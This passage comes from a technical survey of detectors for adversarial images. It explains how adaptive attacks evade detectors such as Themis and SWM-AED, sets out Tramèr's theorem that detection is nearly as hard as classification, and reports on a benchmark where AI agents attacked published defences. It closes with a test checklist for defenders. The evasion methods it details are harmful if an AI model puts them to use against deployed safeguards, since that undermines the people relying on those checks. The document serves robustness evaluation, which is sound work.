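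Themis itself depends on this fact, because it judges each image from only 11 random masks. ME-Net is also a precedent for the second argument. It combines random masks with a rebuilding step that isn't differentiable, and Tramèr and colleagues dealt with both in one attack, using sampling for the masks and approximation for the rebuilding step.

This doesn't prove that Themis would fail, and the published test doesn't settle the question either. Themis has a second classifier that ME-Net lacks, and its outputs might vary so much between masks that a useful sample would be very large.

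Zuo and Zeng also tested only the examples that should be easiest for Themis to detect, those made with $\kappa = 0$, where the wrong class barely wins. They left out higher values because they regarded them as an extra burden on the attacker. A higher value does require a larger perturbation, but it also makes the wrong label harder to undo, as in the linear example.

A more convincing test would guide the attack with an average over sampled masks and an approximation of the inpainting. It would try several values of $\kappa$ and increase the number of sampled masks until the evasion rate stopped rising. The testers would then score the finished images with masks the attack had never used. Good evidence for Themis would be that only about 4% of the images still evaded detection at a given distance.

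### Sliding masks are fixed

SWM-AED should be easier to attack than Themis. Its masks are the same for every image, it fills them with a constant, and its score, SMCE, is an average of entropies. Each entropy changes smoothly with the class probabilities, so an attacker who can read the network's gradients can calculate how every pixel affects the score without sampling or approximation. However, running hundreds of masked copies through the network at each step of the attack would be slow.

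The attacker's two goals are also compatible. SMCE is low when the classifier is confident under every mask, whichever class it chooses, so a more confident wrong answer tends to lower the score. The linear example gives an idea of what evading the detector requires. The clean image has a margin of 4 and a masked entropy of 0.16 bits, and the perturbation is evenly spread.

| Size of perturbation | Lead of the wrong class | Masked entropy (bits) |
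|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.007 |

A perturbation just above 4 fools the classifier. At 8, the perturbed image has the same score as the clean one, and at 9 its score falls below the default threshold of 0.1 bits. The detector therefore roughly doubles the perturbation the attacker needs.

Real attacks already lower the score, although they weren't designed to. The entropies of BIM, PGD, APGD and PIFGSM++ examples resemble those of clean images, and 25 of 100 PGD examples passed the detector in the main results. Li and colleagues argue that the two distributions almost never overlap completely, because a perturbation inevitably disturbs the statistics of an image. But an attacker only needs a score below the threshold.

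The attacks in the experiments targeted only the classifier, so the 75% detection rate for PGD is an upper bound on the worst-case rate at that strength. A proper test would keep the same limit on the perturbation, have the attack lower SMCE while keeping the label wrong, and report how many examples the detector still catches at a fixed false positive rate.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

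Researchers turned to detection partly because it looked easier than labelling adversarial examples correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, ignoring computing time, any detector that is robust to perturbations of a given size can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half that size.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure, since otherwise a detector that rejects everything would be perfect. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given an image $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

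1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker made $\hat{x}$ by moving $x$ a distance of at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector gives a label in step 1, it is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search always finds something, because the clean image $x$ is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may instead find some other image $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

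$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector never accepts an image this close to $x$ with a wrong label, so the label of $x'$ is also correct. By the same logic, an error-correcting code that can detect errors of a certain size can correct errors half as large.

The classifier is slow because step 2 searches a space with thousands of dimensions, and no efficient general method exists for doing that. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The linear example has the same factor of two. The classifier alone withstands a perturbation of up to 4, and adding the entropy detector raises this to about 8.

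### An audit of published detectors

The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. A lower bound on the implied accuracy is

$$1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{share of attacks missed} - \text{classifier's error on clean images}.$$

If the detector has this accuracy against every attack of size $\epsilon$, then there is a classifier, though a slow one, with the same accuracy against attacks of size $\epsilon/2$. Tramèr compared the classifier accuracy implied by each of 14 detectors with that of the best robust classifiers of the time. In 12 cases, the implied accuracy was higher than any existing classifier had achieved. The table shows five of the 14 detectors.

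| Detector | Dataset and perturbation size | Implied accuracy at half the size | Best real classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, Euclidean distance 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, Euclidean distance 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
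| Logit gaps under noise | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |

The most likely explanation is that most of these detectors were tested only against fixed attacks, and that their results don't hold for every attack of the same size. ML-LOO's results have the same problem. It detected 98% of high-confidence PGD examples with a perturbation limit of about 7.7/255, at a false positive rate of 5%. Even if its classifier mislabelled 10% of clean images, the implied accuracy would be 83%, above the 79% of the best real classifier at 4/255.

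A detector can pass this check and still fail against an attacker. The noise detector in the last row of the table passes because its implied accuracy is not extraordinary, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. SWM-AED's PGD results also pass. With a false positive rate of 23%, 25% of attacks missed and a 4% classifier error, the implied accuracy is only 48%.

Failing the check doesn't strictly disprove a detector either, because unlimited computing time might make much better classifiers possible. Tramèr doubts this because adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10. Classifiers therefore seem to be limited by data, and the slow classifier needs no more data than the detector did. Defences with mathematical guarantees also follow the predicted pattern. One certified classifier had an accuracy of 39% at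 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem doesn't cover patch attacks, because the triangle inequality fails for them. Two images that each differ from a third by one patch can differ from each other by two patches. The theorem therefore doesn't limit covering masks, whose certificates hold even when the attacker knows the detector, as long as the patch stays within the assumed size.

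### Raising the attacker's cost

A detector that an informed attacker can evade may still be worth having if evasion is hard. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector forced Carlini and Wagner's attack to make changes about five times as large, although they remained invisible. On MNIST, the density detector forced changes large enough that people might begin to notice them. The audio detector made evasion only 12% harder.

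Randomness seems to help most. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) randomised the threshold of a filter that turns handwritten digits black and white. An attack that allowed for three thresholds at once succeeded on 28.5% to 46.5% of images, depending on the attacker's goal, and left many of the digits unrecognisable. However, this was only one attack, run by the detector's own designers, and He and colleagues later evaded a fixed-threshold version of the filter on every MNIST image they tried.

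Detectors can also catch attackers who don't know about them, and tests with fixed attacks measure this. Such attackers aren't necessarily weak, since strengthening a standard attack was enough to get past feature squeezing. They can also reuse images made to evade other defences. Warren He and colleagues found that adversarial examples made to evade one defence often evaded others too. A defender who counts on attackers not knowing about the detector should therefore test it on the strongest standard attacks and on images made to evade similar detectors.

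### Automated testing

Building a good adaptive attack takes expertise, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could replace that expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could do this work, using 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a student course. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

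The best agent on the published code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded against 11 of 51 defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the simplified versions, succeeding against 18 of 24. Attacks cost about $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. These figures are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what an attacker can automate now, because much more capable agents have come out since.

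Most of the failures also had little to do with how robust the defences were. The best agent got only 31 of the 51 programs running in a usable form, and no model could attack any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of one software library. A defender can use an agent as a cheap first test, but should not treat its failure as evidence that a detector works. Carlini and colleagues add that a success doesn't prove that a defence is broken either, because they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences.

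### A defender's test list

1. **Write down what the attacker may change and by how much.** Assume the attacker knows the classifier, the masks, the filling and the threshold. If the detector is random, assume the attacker knows how it draws the masks but not which ones it will draw.

2. **Settle the whole detector before the adaptive test.** If the results lead to a change, repeat the test on the new version with a new attack. An attack that an earlier version resisted doesn't count.

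3. **Start with strong fixed attacks at several strengths.** Include high values of $\kappa$ and PGD with many steps. If the detector fails here, it needs no further testing.

4. **Attack the classifier and detector together.** The attack's objective should improve only when the image gets closer to fooling both. For SMCE, this means a wrong label and a low average entropy, and for ML-LOO, a wrong label and an ordinary spread of attributions.

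5. **Average over random masks during the attack, and use new masks for scoring.** Run the detector several times on each finished image. If it catches an image 90% of the time, an attacker who can submit that image 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once.

6. **Check that the attack itself works.** It should beat the fixed attacks, and more steps or restarts should no longer improve it. With no limit on the perturbation, it should succeed every time. If a method without gradients does better, the gradients are probably misleading.

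7. **Count an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it.** Suppose two attacks each get 30% of images past the detector, but on entirely different images. An attacker who can try both succeeds on 60%.

8. **Compare the system with and without the detector.** Report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, the size of the perturbation that evasion requires, and the computing time. Include an adversarially trained classifier, and check whether the results imply an implausibly good one by Tramèr's theorem.

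9. **Use more than one dataset.** Carlini and Wagner found a detector that worked on MNIST only because the borders of its digits are almost always black, while the attacks changed them slightly. It was useless on CIFAR-10.

10. **Publish the code, the trained models and the attacked images.** Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code, and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them before they could test them.
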